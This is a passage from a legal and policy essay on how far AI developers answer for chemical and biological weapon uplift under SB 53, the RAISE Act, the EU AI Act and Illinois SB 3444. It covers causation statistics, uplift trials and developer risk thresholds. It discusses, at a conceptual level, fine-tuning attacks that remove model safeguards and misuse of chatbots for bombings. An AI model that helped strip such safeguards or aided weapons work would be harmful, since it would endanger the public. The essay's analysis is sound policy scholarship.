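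The clause is also evidence of what "materially" means. It describes harm "caused by" a model in combination with software, where the model did not materially contribute to the harm. That makes sense only if a model can be one of the causes of a harm without contributing materially. This is a reason not to treat every cause as material, though the clause does not show how much more is necessary.

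California's product-liability law has a similar rule. *O'Neil v. Crane Co.* (2012) concerned companies that had supplied valves and pumps for warships, where sailors breathed asbestos from other companies' parts. The state's Supreme Court held that a manufacturer is not liable for harm from another's product unless its own product contributed substantially to the harm, or it participated substantially in creating a harmful combination. A court could apply the first condition to SB 53. The second would cover a developer that designed the dangerous combination, while the exclusion, on the reading above, would exempt that developer.

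These clauses will be hardest to apply to AI agents, which are programs in which a model selects the next step and the other software to call. A single task may involve dozens of tools, each of which may do its own job without any help from the model. But the model chooses the tools, orders the steps and corrects errors, which is the same kind of help that made scattered public facts useful to a beginner. A developer could rely on the exclusion for a model that merely relays messages, but that defense would rarely succeed if the model runs the whole task.

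### Later training under SB 53

Under SB 53, which has no category of derivatives, later training counts towards the threshold of 10^26 operations, so a company can't stay below it by dividing its training into stages. The total includes the original training run and any fine-tuning, reinforcement learning (training by reward) or other material modification that "the developer applies to a preceding foundation model".

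The Act imposes duties only on a "frontier developer", which must itself have used, or intend to use, that much computing power. The fine-tuner in the example has a frontier model because its copy was trained with 2 × 10^26 operations before the fine-tuning began. But the fine-tuner itself used only 10^22 operations, so it is not a frontier developer. Neither is the integrator, which trained nothing. Neither company has any duty under the Act, however large its contribution.

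A frontier model can apparently exist without a frontier developer. Suppose one company publishes a model trained with 9 × 10^25 operations, and another trains it further with 2 × 10^25. The finished model is above the threshold at 1.1 × 10^26, but neither company used 10^26 operations itself. A court could count the first company's training run towards the second company's total, since the Act counts it towards the model's total. But the words "the person has used" suggest that only a company's own training counts.

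The definition of "deploy" matters more for the original developer in the example. To deploy a model means to make it available to others for "use, modification, copying, or combination with other software". Publishing weights for people to alter is therefore itself deployment, and the developer can't easily argue that its deployment ended when someone changed the model.

SB 53 does not expressly require developers to test what their models could do after other people modify them. A developer could test only the version it releases, with its refusals in place. If it then said that publishing the weights posed no catastrophic risk, that statement might be misleading, because the risk from deployment includes the risk from foreseeable modification.

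The duty to report incidents also works poorly for open-weight models. Reportable incidents include "unauthorized" modification of a model's weights that results in death or injury, but a licence that lets everyone modify a model authorises the fine-tuner's changes. The developer would therefore have to report the attack only if it counted as harm from a catastrophic risk. It might never discover that its model was involved, because the attacker's conversations with the model did not take place on the developer's computers.

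### New York's 2025 testing duty

The version of the RAISE Act that the New York State Senate passed in June 2025, since repealed, dealt with later changes to a model more directly. It required developers to describe in detail how they tested whether a model could "be modified", "be combined with other software", run with more computing power or help create another frontier model in ways that increased the risk of critical harm.

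The June text also counted a distilled model, meaning a smaller model trained on a larger one's answers, as a frontier model if the computing for it cost more than $5 million. SB 53 does not mention distillation, so it probably does not cover a small distilled model, even one nearly as capable as the original.

Responsibility moved to another company only if the developer transferred all its intellectual property rights. An open licence does not do that, so the fine-tuner in the example would not have taken the developer's place. The harm also had to be reasonably preventable, and disputing this would have been the developer's best defence, because a developer can't watch for suspicious conversations with downloaded copies. The attorney general would probably have had to point to something the developer could have done before release, such as leaving dangerous material out of the training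 data.

### When a modifier becomes a provider in the EU

The AI Act does not specify when someone who modifies a model becomes its provider. Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), a modifier becomes the provider of the modified model only if the change makes a "significant" difference to the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The indicative threshold is a modification that takes more than a third of the computation used to train the original.

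For the model in the example, a third is about 6.7 × 10^25 operations. The fine-tuner used 0.005% of the original computation, so the developer would remain the provider. The European Commission expects few modifications to pass the test at present, and its *General FAQ* refers to "exceptional circumstances".

For a model trained with 10^26 operations, the EU threshold is almost the same as SB 1047's threshold of 3 × 10^25. For a model trained with 10^27 operations, the EU threshold is about eleven times SB 1047's. The European Commission chose a relative threshold because making the same change to a larger model takes more computation. That reasoning is sensible if the aim is to treat large and small models alike, but it is less convincing for weapons, because a fine-tuner could spend 10^26 operations on the largest models without becoming responsible for what it added.

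If modifiers cannot know or estimate the computation used to train the original model, they must use a fixed threshold. For models with systemic risk, this is a third of 10^25, or about 3.3 × 10^24 operations. In the example, the fixed threshold is a twentieth of the one based on the model's actual computation, so a developer that keeps its figures secret can make modifiers responsible after much less computation of their own.

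Computation is only an indication, and the guidelines do not bind the courts. The guidelines suggest that who controls the weights may also matter when a customer fine-tunes a model through the developer's own service. CADE's *European Commission clarifies obligations for general-purpose AI models under AI Act* reports that later answers from the AI Office also link responsibility to how much the model was modified and who has operational control over the resulting system.

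The integrator would be the provider of an AI system and have different duties, while the developer would still be responsible for the model inside it. The specialist program is probably not a general-purpose model. Under the guidelines, for example, a model that can only simulate weather or physical systems falls outside the definition even if its training used 10^24 operations. So the developer is the only company in this scenario with a duty to assess systemic risk. It keeps that duty even if it publishes the weights under a free licence, because the exemptions for open-source models do not apply to models with systemic risk.

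A developer that has signed the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* must consider, as far as reasonably foreseeable, the other software into which people may integrate its model. Its safeguards must be robust against "fine-tuning attacks" and take account of how it releases the model. It must also update its risk report if new tools or integrations materially undermine its reasons for thinking the risk acceptable. It can monitor software repositories and public forums for such changes. The developer would therefore have to consider in advance how a version that is better at chemistry and connected to a molecular program could help a beginner.

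### Whether developers can answer for later changes

Developers of open-weight models argue that they cannot take responsibility for what strangers do to their models. Once the weights are public, a developer cannot recall them, monitor their use or test every version that somebody might make. The computer scientist Andrew Ng made a related argument against SB 1047, comparing AI to an electric motor, which people can put into a blender or a guided bomb. On this view, the law should regulate dangerous applications such as the bomb rather than the underlying technology.

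New York's product-liability law gives the argument some support. In *Robinson v. Reed-Prentice* (1980), a worker injured his hand in a moulding machine after his employer had cut a hole in its safety gate. The state's highest court held that the manufacturer was not liable for a defective design, despite evidence that it knew about the employer's practice, because the employer's change had made a safe machine dangerous. But in *Liriano v. Hobart* (1998) the same court held that a manufacturer may still have a duty to warn about dangerous modifications it can foresee. California's standard jury instruction is less generous to manufacturers and excuses them only if the modification was too extraordinary to foresee. Whether model weights are a "product" is open to dispute, but the same disagreement about foreseeable changes applies to them.

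The reply to the developers is that these changes are easy to predict, as the alterations to Llama 2 and Evo showed. A developer that releases a model under an open licence invites people to modify it and should expect them to do so. It can foresee that somebody will improve the model's ability in chemistry and connect it to scientific software, even if it cannot foresee who will do the fine-tuning or which specialist program they will use. It can also try such changes itself before release, and a few $10,000 experiments are a small expense for a company that has spent more than $100 million on training.

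The motor analogy is weaker for the same reason. Almost any other motor would serve as well in a bomb, and the maker would learn nothing useful by testing its motor in one, but a developer can find out whether its model, after an inexpensive modification, makes a beginner three times as likely to succeed.

This does not make the developer answerable for everything. The European Commission considers that the original provider "cannot reasonably foresee the change in systemic risk" from modifications above its one-third threshold. That seems fair when another company has largely rebuilt the model. But below the threshold, the amount of computation is a poor guide to what the developer could have foreseen. A little fine-tuning on rare, unpublished data could add a capability that the developer could not have tested for, while much more training on ordinary text might add very little. A better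 test would be whether the developer could have discovered the danger before release, at reasonable cost, with data and tools that others could also get.

Open-weight developers also object that such a duty would discourage them from publishing at all. Researchers would lose models they can inspect, and hospitals and small firms would lose models they can run privately. These losses are real, and the case for accepting them depends on how much danger the open model adds to what people can already download. Under SB 1047, developers could not have used a licence to avoid liability for their own violations, because the bill would have voided any contract term that shifted that liability to someone else in exchange for access to their products.

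If the developer were excused in the example, nobody would have had a duty under SB 53 to consider the danger, because the fine-tuner and the integrator used too little computation to be covered and the attacker is not a developer. The injured could still sue any of the three companies for negligence. Claims against the fine-tuner and the integrator would be the hardest to win, because neither company's work, taken alone, was more likely than not necessary for the harm.

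## Proving a model's contribution before and after an attack

People who sue a developer after an attack must prove that its conduct more likely than not caused their own injuries. A regulator enforcing a duty that applies before an attack often has no injury to trace to the developer. It needs to show that the developer assessed or managed a risk badly, given what it could have known at the time about everyone who might use the model. Uplift is relevant to both, but an increase large enough to concern a regulator may be too small to prove causation in a lawsuit.

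### The share of attacks that depend on a model

In the running example, ten in a thousand attackers would succeed with web search and thirty with the model, so twenty of the thirty successes, or 67%, depend on the model. More generally, if a model multiplies the chance of success by R, one in every R successes would have happened anyway, so the share attributable to the model is 1 − 1/R.

| Chance without the model | Chance with it | R | Attributable share | Extra attacks per 1,000 attempts |
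|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.5% | 1.5 | 33% | 5 |
| 1% | 2% | 2 | 50% | 10 |
| 1% | 3% | 3 | 67% | 20 |
| 10% | 15% | 1.5 | 33% | 50 |
| 0.01% | 0.1% | 10 | 90% | 0.9 |

A civil plaintiff has to show a probability above 50%. If the only evidence is the average effect on similar people, R must be above 2. At exactly 2 the evidence is evenly balanced, and the plaintiff loses because they have the burden of proof.

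American courts have used this reasoning in cases about drugs and toxic substances. In *Daubert v. Merrell Dow* (1995), two families claimed that a morning-sickness drug had caused birth defects. A federal appeals court required statistical evidence that the drug more than doubled the risk, though it accepted that a smaller increase might be enough when combined with evidence about the individual child. In *Landrigan v. Celotex* (1992), a case about asbestos and colon cancer, New Jersey's highest court refused to treat a doubling as a fixed requirement, because an expert might be able to rule out other likely causes of the patient's cancer.

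The formula assumes that the model never ruins an attempt that would have worked without it. Suppose four of the ten people who would have succeeded with web search failed because the model misled them. Then only six of the thirty successes would have happened without the model, and the attributable share would be 80% instead of 67%. For a fixed group of attackers, the attributable share is therefore at least 1 − 1/R.

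It also assumes that the model doesn't change how many people try. Suppose a thousand people would have tried with web search and ten would have succeeded, but the model encourages two thousand to try and thirty succeed. R is then only 1.5 per attempt, even though twenty of the thirty attacks would not have happened without the model. A developer can also object that the average may not describe this attacker. A model might multiply beginners' chances by five and barely help chemists, so a combined figure would be wrong for both groups.

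In a claim about a missing safeguard, R has to be the attacker's chance of success with the released model divided by the chance with a safer version of it. If the chance is 3% with the released model, 2% with the safeguard added and 1% without the model, R is 1.5. Only a third of the successes then depend on the missing safeguard, although two-thirds depend on the model.

A regulator has good reason to care about an R below 2. When a model raises the chance of success from 1% to 1.5%, it adds five attacks per thousand attempts, but nobody hurt in the fifteen successful attacks can show that theirs was one of the five, so the developer would pay nothing. If the model raised the chance to 3%, the developer could have to pay for all thirty attacks, although the model caused only twenty. Courts could avoid both errors by awarding each victim the share of their losses attributable to the model.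 Some American courts do something like this for patients whose doctors' mistakes reduced their chance of recovery, but they have mostly confined the idea to medical cases.

R is also a poor measure of danger. In the last row of the table, the model multiplies the chance of success by ten but adds less than one successful attack per thousand attempts. In the row above it, the model adds fifty per thousand. The plaintiff has a much better statistical case in the last row, but a regulator should worry much more about the model in the row above.

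### What uplift trials have measured

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public trial of whether models help novices in a laboratory. The trial randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates, to two groups. About half could use the internet and leading models with the developers' safety filters off. The others had the internet with AI tools blocked. Over eight weeks, in 39 four-hour sessions, the participants worked alone on five tasks that together resemble the process of making a virus from its genetic sequence. None of the tasks involved a dangerous pathogen.

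On the trial's main measure, four of the 77 people with models completed the three central tasks (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without (6.6%). That gives an R of 0.79, which suggests no benefit, but with so few successes the 95% confidence interval ran from 0.24 to 2.62. At the top of that range, 62% of successes would be attributable to the models. The trial therefore did not show that models double a novice's chance of success, but this result did not rule it out.

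Other measures suggested that the models helped more. People with access succeeded at growing cells 69% of the time, against 55% for those without, and did so about six days sooner. They did better at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. The team later added a statistical analysis of all the tasks combined, which estimated an R of about 1.4 for a typical task, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.62. An R of 1.4 means that about 30% of successes are attributable to the model, well short of what a plaintiff needs.

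Multiplying the figures for separate tasks is unsafe because the tasks shared participants, and a person who is good at one may be good at the others. A plaintiff might argue that small gains compound, and cube 1.42 to get nearly 2.9 for three tasks, but the same analysis estimated an R of only 1.32 for completing the three central tasks together.

The developer in the running example would probably cite this trial if somebody sued it. But far fewer participants succeeded than the researchers had expected (18.8% without models and 40.4% with them), so the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. The participants also did not have to obtain materials or set up a laboratory, as a real attacker would with or without a model's help.

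The trial also gives reason to be cautious about expert predictions. Parry, Williams and colleagues surveyed 30 people with strong forecasting records, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*. According to Hong's team, the forecast was 12% without models and 27% with them. If a court had relied on that forecast, R would have been 2.25 and the plaintiff would have passed the more-likely-than-not test.

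*Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, November 2026) reports a re-examination of the transcripts and laboratory notebooks. It found that the models had often given bad advice at a planning step that needed no hands-on skill, although many people had blamed the disappointing results on novices' lack of such skill. Of the 60 participants with models who got as far as requesting materials for one task, 31 used the wrong materials or the wrong method in their last attempt. Of the 29 who got both right, 12 (41%) succeeded. The analysts acknowledge that the other 31 might have failed anyway. But they also found that 2026 models no longer make several of these mistakes, so a trial of last year's models is weak evidence about a model in use today.

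Tests on a computer show much larger gains. Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, gave 57 novices difficult biology problems, with or without access to models. Those with models were 4.16 times as accurate, with a confidence interval of 2.63 to 6.87, wholly above 2. Novices with models beat experts who had only the internet on three of the four question sets with a comparable expert score, though the experts had just 15 to 30 minutes per question.

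The study counted correct answers, so it would be a mistake to put 4.16 into the formula and tell jurors that the model caused 76% of attacks. The result is better evidence that a model's help is "expert-level" under SB 53 than that it materially contributed to anyone's injury. Even in the study, the models often scored higher alone than the novices did with them, so a good answer from a model does not always lead to a good decision by its user.

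A review article, *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), calls the evidence on laboratory uplift mixed and suggests that users with basic university training may gain more than complete beginners, because they ask better questions and can judge the answers. Hong's team found no effect of earlier biology experience on the cell-growing task, although their participants were all fairly inexperienced. The attacker in the running example has no scientific training, so either side could argue that the trial participants were the wrong comparison.

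### How Anthropic turns statutory words into thresholds

Regulators and plaintiffs can also use system cards, the documents in which developers report a model's tests at its release. Anthropic applies the same two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons in its own safety policy and in the framework it wrote to comply with SB 53 and the EU's Code.

A model reaches the lower threshold, CB-1, if it can "significantly help" people with "basic technical backgrounds", such as an undergraduate science degree, make or obtain a known type of weapon and use it with potentially catastrophic results. It reaches the higher threshold, CB-2, which concerns new weapons, if it can "functionally substitute for the scarce human expertise" that is now the main obstacle, so that a well-resourced team would no longer need to recruit a world-leading specialist.

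"Expert-level assistance" in SB 53 can mean help as good as an expert would give, which roughly matches CB-1, or help that an expert would need, which roughly matches CB-2. Neither threshold uses the Act's figure of fifty people, and CB-1 does not expressly cover the attacker in the example, who lacks even a basic technical background.

In September 2026, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 treated the model as having CB-1 capabilities but not CB-2. The company found only modest differences from an earlier model, Claude Mythos 5.1, and no improvement in several of the weaknesses that had kept Mythos 5.1 below the CB-2 threshold. The CB-1 classification may not be a firm finding. Anthropic had said of Mythos 5.1 that it was hard to be fully confident whether a model passes CB-1, and that it applied the matching safeguards as a precaution.

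Claude Mythos 5.2 followed in November. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), it is the same underlying model as Fable 5.2, but Fable has stronger biology safeguards. Fable is open to everyone, while organisations must apply for Mythos. Anthropic decided that Mythos 5.2 was also below CB-2. Mowshowitz (2026) quotes the evidence in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*. In a planning exercise, graders estimated that the participants' work would have taken 15 working days to reproduce without the model, up from 8.4 for Opus 5.5. But no report scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility, and the model still overestimated how original its ideas were.

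Saved working days measure how much easier a task becomes, which would have been directly relevant under New York's repealed "substantially easier or more likely" test. They cannot be used in the attribution formula, which needs chances of success. Most participants in the exercise also said that without the model they could not have finished within the 16 hours allowed. That resembles a but-for test, but an attacker who spends months on a plan does not have a 16-hour deadline.

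Experts disagree about how good a model's help is. For Mythos 5.1, Anthropic asked specialists to rate uplift from 0 (nothing useful beyond textbooks and simple web searches) to 4 (insights comparable to those of a world-leading expert), with 3 meaning "expert-level" guidance. The biologists' median score was 2. Two chemists thought the model comparable to a knowledgeable expert, and a third gave it 0. A jury deciding whether a model's chemistry help was "expert-level" under SB 53 could therefore hear qualified witnesses give opposite answers.

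Mowshowitz agreed that Mythos 5.2 was below CB-2 but complained that nobody outside the company knows what score would have crossed the threshold, and doubted that the method would catch a sudden jump in capability before release. MCNAIR's *Review of the CB risk determination* had already noted that Anthropic's conclusion about Mythos 5.1 rested mostly on human testers' judgements. The threshold can also change, since Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) lists an updated one for new weapons.

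A model can also fall below a company's threshold and still meet a statutory one. Anthropic judged the earlier Mythos 5 to be below CB-2, but said that without safeguards it could "significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors". A court could easily regard significant uplift as a material contribution. California's rules of evidence bar the use of precautions taken after an accident to prove negligence, but they don't protect a system card published before an attack. The company would have to explain that it had classified the model cautiously, and jurors might well accept that if the safeguards were good.

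### Las Vegas and Palm Springs

On 1 January 2025, Matthew Livelsberger, a serving US Army Special Forces soldier, shot himself in a Tesla Cybertruck outside the Trump hotel in Las Vegas just before the fuel and fireworks inside it exploded. Seven people nearby suffered minor injuries. Police said he had used ChatGPT while planning the attack and that some of his questions concerned explosives, ammunition and fireworks. The sheriff said it was the first US case he knew of in which someone had used ChatGPT to help build such a device.

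OpenAI replied that the chatbot had given information already available on the internet and had warned against harmful or illegal activities. If that is true, the records show that Livelsberger asked for help and received some, but not that he needed it. He was a trained soldier, and fireworks and fuel are easy to buy. If his chance of success was, say, 60% without the chatbot and 65% with it, only about 8% of successful attacks made with the chatbot's help would have failed without it.

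In the second case, Guy Bartkus set off a car bomb outside a fertility clinic in Palm Springs, California, on 17 May 2025. The explosion killed him and injured four other people. In a criminal complaint against another man, Daniel Park, the FBI later said that records from an AI chat program showed Bartkus had used it to research explosives. Prosecutors accused Park of sending Bartkus large amounts of a chemical used in bombs and charged him with providing material support to terrorists. According to the FBI, the two men had also experimented together in Bartkus's garage. Park died in custody in June 2025, so no jury heard the evidence.

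The type of explosive was widely known long before chatbots existed. Bartkus also had a collaborator and, if the charges were true, a supplier without whom he might have had nothing to detonate. The chatbot could still have helped him, but investigators wanted to show what Bartkus had planned and what Park had done, so they had no reason to work out how the attack would have gone without it.

Neither bombing would have met SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk, even if the chatbots' help had been decisive. Both bombs were conventional, and each attack injured far fewer than fifty people.

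Conversation logs can show what a person asked, what the model answered, when, and whether it refused or gave a warning. They also show whether a monitor flagged the account, if the developer stores that information. The logs can't show whether the person believed an answer or acted on it. An attacker may also have used library books, a second chatbot or a friend's help. If the model runs on the attacker's own computer, the developer will have no logs.

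Logs are most useful when investigators can match them with physical evidence. In the running example, suppose the attacker described a failed attempt, the model identified the mistake, and police found that the device followed the corrected method. That would be good evidence of but-for causation even if the average R for such attackers were only 1.5. If notebooks showed instead that the attacker had a working plan before first opening the chatbot, the developer could win despite an average R of 3. The New Jersey court had this kind of individual evidence in mind in *Landrigan*.

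Monitoring can also produce evidence before any attack. In September 2026, Anthropic reported that it had blocked scientists who used its models "in ways that could support biological weapons development" (CBS News, *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI*, 2026). Such a record shows what the company noticed and how it responded, but it is weak evidence of uplift, because the scientists may have been able to do the work without the models.

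### Lawsuits over violence by chatbot users

The first lawsuits about violence by chatbot users have not depended on technical uplift. In December 2025, the estate of Suzanne Adams sued OpenAI and Microsoft in California. Her son killed her and then himself in Connecticut, and the estate alleges that ChatGPT strengthened his delusion that she was plotting against him. He needed no instructions to kill her, and the estate's theory concerns his motive, so a study of whether chatbots make people more capable would be irrelevant. The relevant comparison is with what he would have believed and done if ChatGPT had challenged him.

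A case in British Columbia concerns what OpenAI knew before a mass shooting at Tumbler Ridge in February 2026. After the shooting, the company acknowledged that it had banned an account belonging to the attacker the previous year because of violent content. It had considered telling the police but decided that the conversations did not show a sufficiently credible and imminent threat. The family of a girl wounded in the shooting sued. To prove causation, they would need evidence about police work more than about the chatbot, because they would have to show what the police could have done with a warning months before the attack.

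Plaintiffs suing over a chemical or biological attack would face these difficulties as well as the problem of measuring uplift. Federal accomplice law would seldom help them after *Taamneh*, so they would probably rely on negligence or product liability. They would need the developer's logs and internal test results. Courts can order a company to hand these over once a lawsuit is under way, but plaintiffs must first know which company to sue and have enough evidence to survive an early motion to dismiss.

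### Illinois's SB 3444: a definition of harm used as a shield

In February 2026, Illinois senator Bill Cunningham introduced a bill that would have ruled out many such suits. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act* (2026), or SB 3444, defined "critical harm" much as New York's 2025 texts did. It used the same thresholds of 100 people dead or seriously injured, or $1 billion of damage, and the same phrase, "caused or materially enabled".

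The bill used the definition to protect developers. A developer that had published a safety protocol and a transparency report, and had followed the protocol before release, would be liable for a critical harm only if it had caused the harm intentionally or recklessly. A developer could also qualify for this protection by producing a similar protocol and then either agreeing to the EU's safety requirements or letting a federal agency test its models.

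SB 3444 reversed developers' usual incentives. Under the other statutes, a developer wants "materially enabled" to require a great deal of help, so that fewer harms count. Under SB 3444, a developer facing a lawsuit would have benefited from a low standard, because the protection applied only to critical harms. It might have argued that its model had not caused the injuries and, in the alternative, that the model had materially enabled them. Lawyers may make such inconsistent arguments, though the second would be awkward to put to a jury.

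The casualty threshold also made it harder to sue over larger harms. In the running example, the sixty injured people could sue for negligence because there were fewer than 100 of them. If the same release had seriously injured 120 people, it would have been a critical harm, and their claims would have failed unless they could prove recklessness. *OpenAI is backing a state bill to shield AI companies from lawsuits* (Tolomia, 2026) lists the use of AI to develop a CBRN weapon as a critical harm in its own right, which would have protected the developer in both cases. However, the bill's text also requires the casualties or the damage.

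Recklessness usually means consciously ignoring a substantial risk. A developer that found its model could guide beginners to a chemical weapon and released it without safeguards might well have been reckless. A developer that tested carelessly and found nothing would probably have been only negligent, and therefore protected. The bill required a summary of the company's testing procedures but set no minimum standard for them. It also required the company to follow its protocol only "prior to the release", so the company would not have lost its protection simply by ignoring a flagged account afterwards.

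The bill was an OpenAI initiative, according to *Illinois Senate subcommittee holds hearing on legislation to regulate AI* (Cutinello, 2026). Tolomia quotes an OpenAI spokesperson as saying it would reduce the risk of serious harm while letting people and businesses use the technology. Another OpenAI representative testified against a "patchwork" of state rules, and the bill would have stopped applying once the federal government adopted overlapping requirements. One can reasonably argue that a company that follows agreed safety rules should know in advance what it might have to pay, and that liability for a single catastrophe could bankrupt a careful developer.

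That argument supports limiting damages better than it supports leaving victims with nothing. Since 1957, the Price-Anderson Act has limited the liability of American nuclear operators, but it also requires insurance and a shared industry fund to compensate people after an accident. SB 3444 created no fund. At the hearing Cutinello reported, Scott Wisor of the Secure AI Project, speaking about the AI bills as a group, said at least three leading companies had disclosed that their models might meaningfully help novices pursue biological weapons. If developers can foresee that danger, it is hard to justify excusing them from ordinary care in the worst cases.

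The Senate did not vote on SB 3444 before the spring deadlines. It extended the bill's committee deadline three times and sent it back to the Assignments committee on 22 May 2026, according to the Illinois General Assembly's *SB3444* (2026) page. Illinois enacted SB 315 that summer instead.

### Testing beforehand or paying afterwards

In 1984 the economist Steven Shavell argued that safety regulation works better than lawsuits when companies could not pay for the harm they might cause, or when they are likely to escape being sued. Both conditions apply to mass-casualty attacks. The damages could exceed what a developer owns, and a developer whose model raises attackers' chances of success by half may never lose a case, however many attacks occur.

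Shavell also identified two advantages of liability. Companies often know more about their own risks than regulators do, and courts spend time only on harms that have happened, whereas every developer must pay for required assessments even if no attack takes place. The first advantage is strong for AI because a developer has the model, the logs and the testers. The second is weaker when a single failure could injure thousands of people, because compensation cannot undo their injuries.

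Under a law that imposes assessment duties, like SB 53, a company can test a model, publish worrying results and release it anyway. The risk of a negligence suit gives the company a reason to act on the results, but it may also tempt the company to test less thoroughly, because a jury could see what it finds. A legal duty to test reduces that temptation, particularly if outsiders choose or check the tests.

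Courts can also shift the burden of proof to a company whose failures left gaps in the evidence. In *Haft v. Lone Palm Hotel* (1970), a father and son drowned in a California motel pool that had neither a lifeguard nor the warning sign the law required. Nobody saw what happened, partly because there was no lifeguard. The state's Supreme Court held that once the family had proved the violation, the motel had to prove that it had not caused the deaths. A court could treat a developer similarly if it had promised in its framework to run an uplift trial or keep conversation logs, failed to do so, and then argued that nobody could show how much its model had helped.
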